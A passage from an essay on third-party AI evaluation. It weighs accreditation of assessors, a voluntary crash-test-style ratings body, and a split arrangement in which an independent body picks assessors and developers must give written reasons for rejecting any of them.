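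Accreditation would help readers tell a serious assessment from one done as a favour. It could also make assessors more alike, since applicants will learn to do what the examiners expect, and a small group with an unusual method may not be able to afford the paperwork. Brundage and colleagues try to avoid this by standardising the process while leaving auditors free to choose methods and change scope. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, wants repeatable tests as well as access and expertise. Repeatable tests also encourage common methods.

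A voluntary body may be enough for simple comparisons. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points to Euro NCAP, which has published standardised crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997, although manufacturers don't have to take part. The post suggests that AI companies give their private tests to outside organisations, which would run them and share the results but keep the questions secret. This would work for any model the public can buy, just as crash testers can get a car without the manufacturer's help, but it would not work for a model's internals or training records, which outsiders can't get without the developer's cooperation.

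Dividing responsibility for choosing assessors seems more promising than giving it all to one party. An independent body would choose the assessors and give important questions to two of them. The developer would vet individuals for security and could reject someone only with a written reason that the body can see. A government would make the arrangement compulsory, at least for the most capable models. Until then, developers could adopt the rule on rejections themselves by publishing how many proposed assessors they turned away and why.
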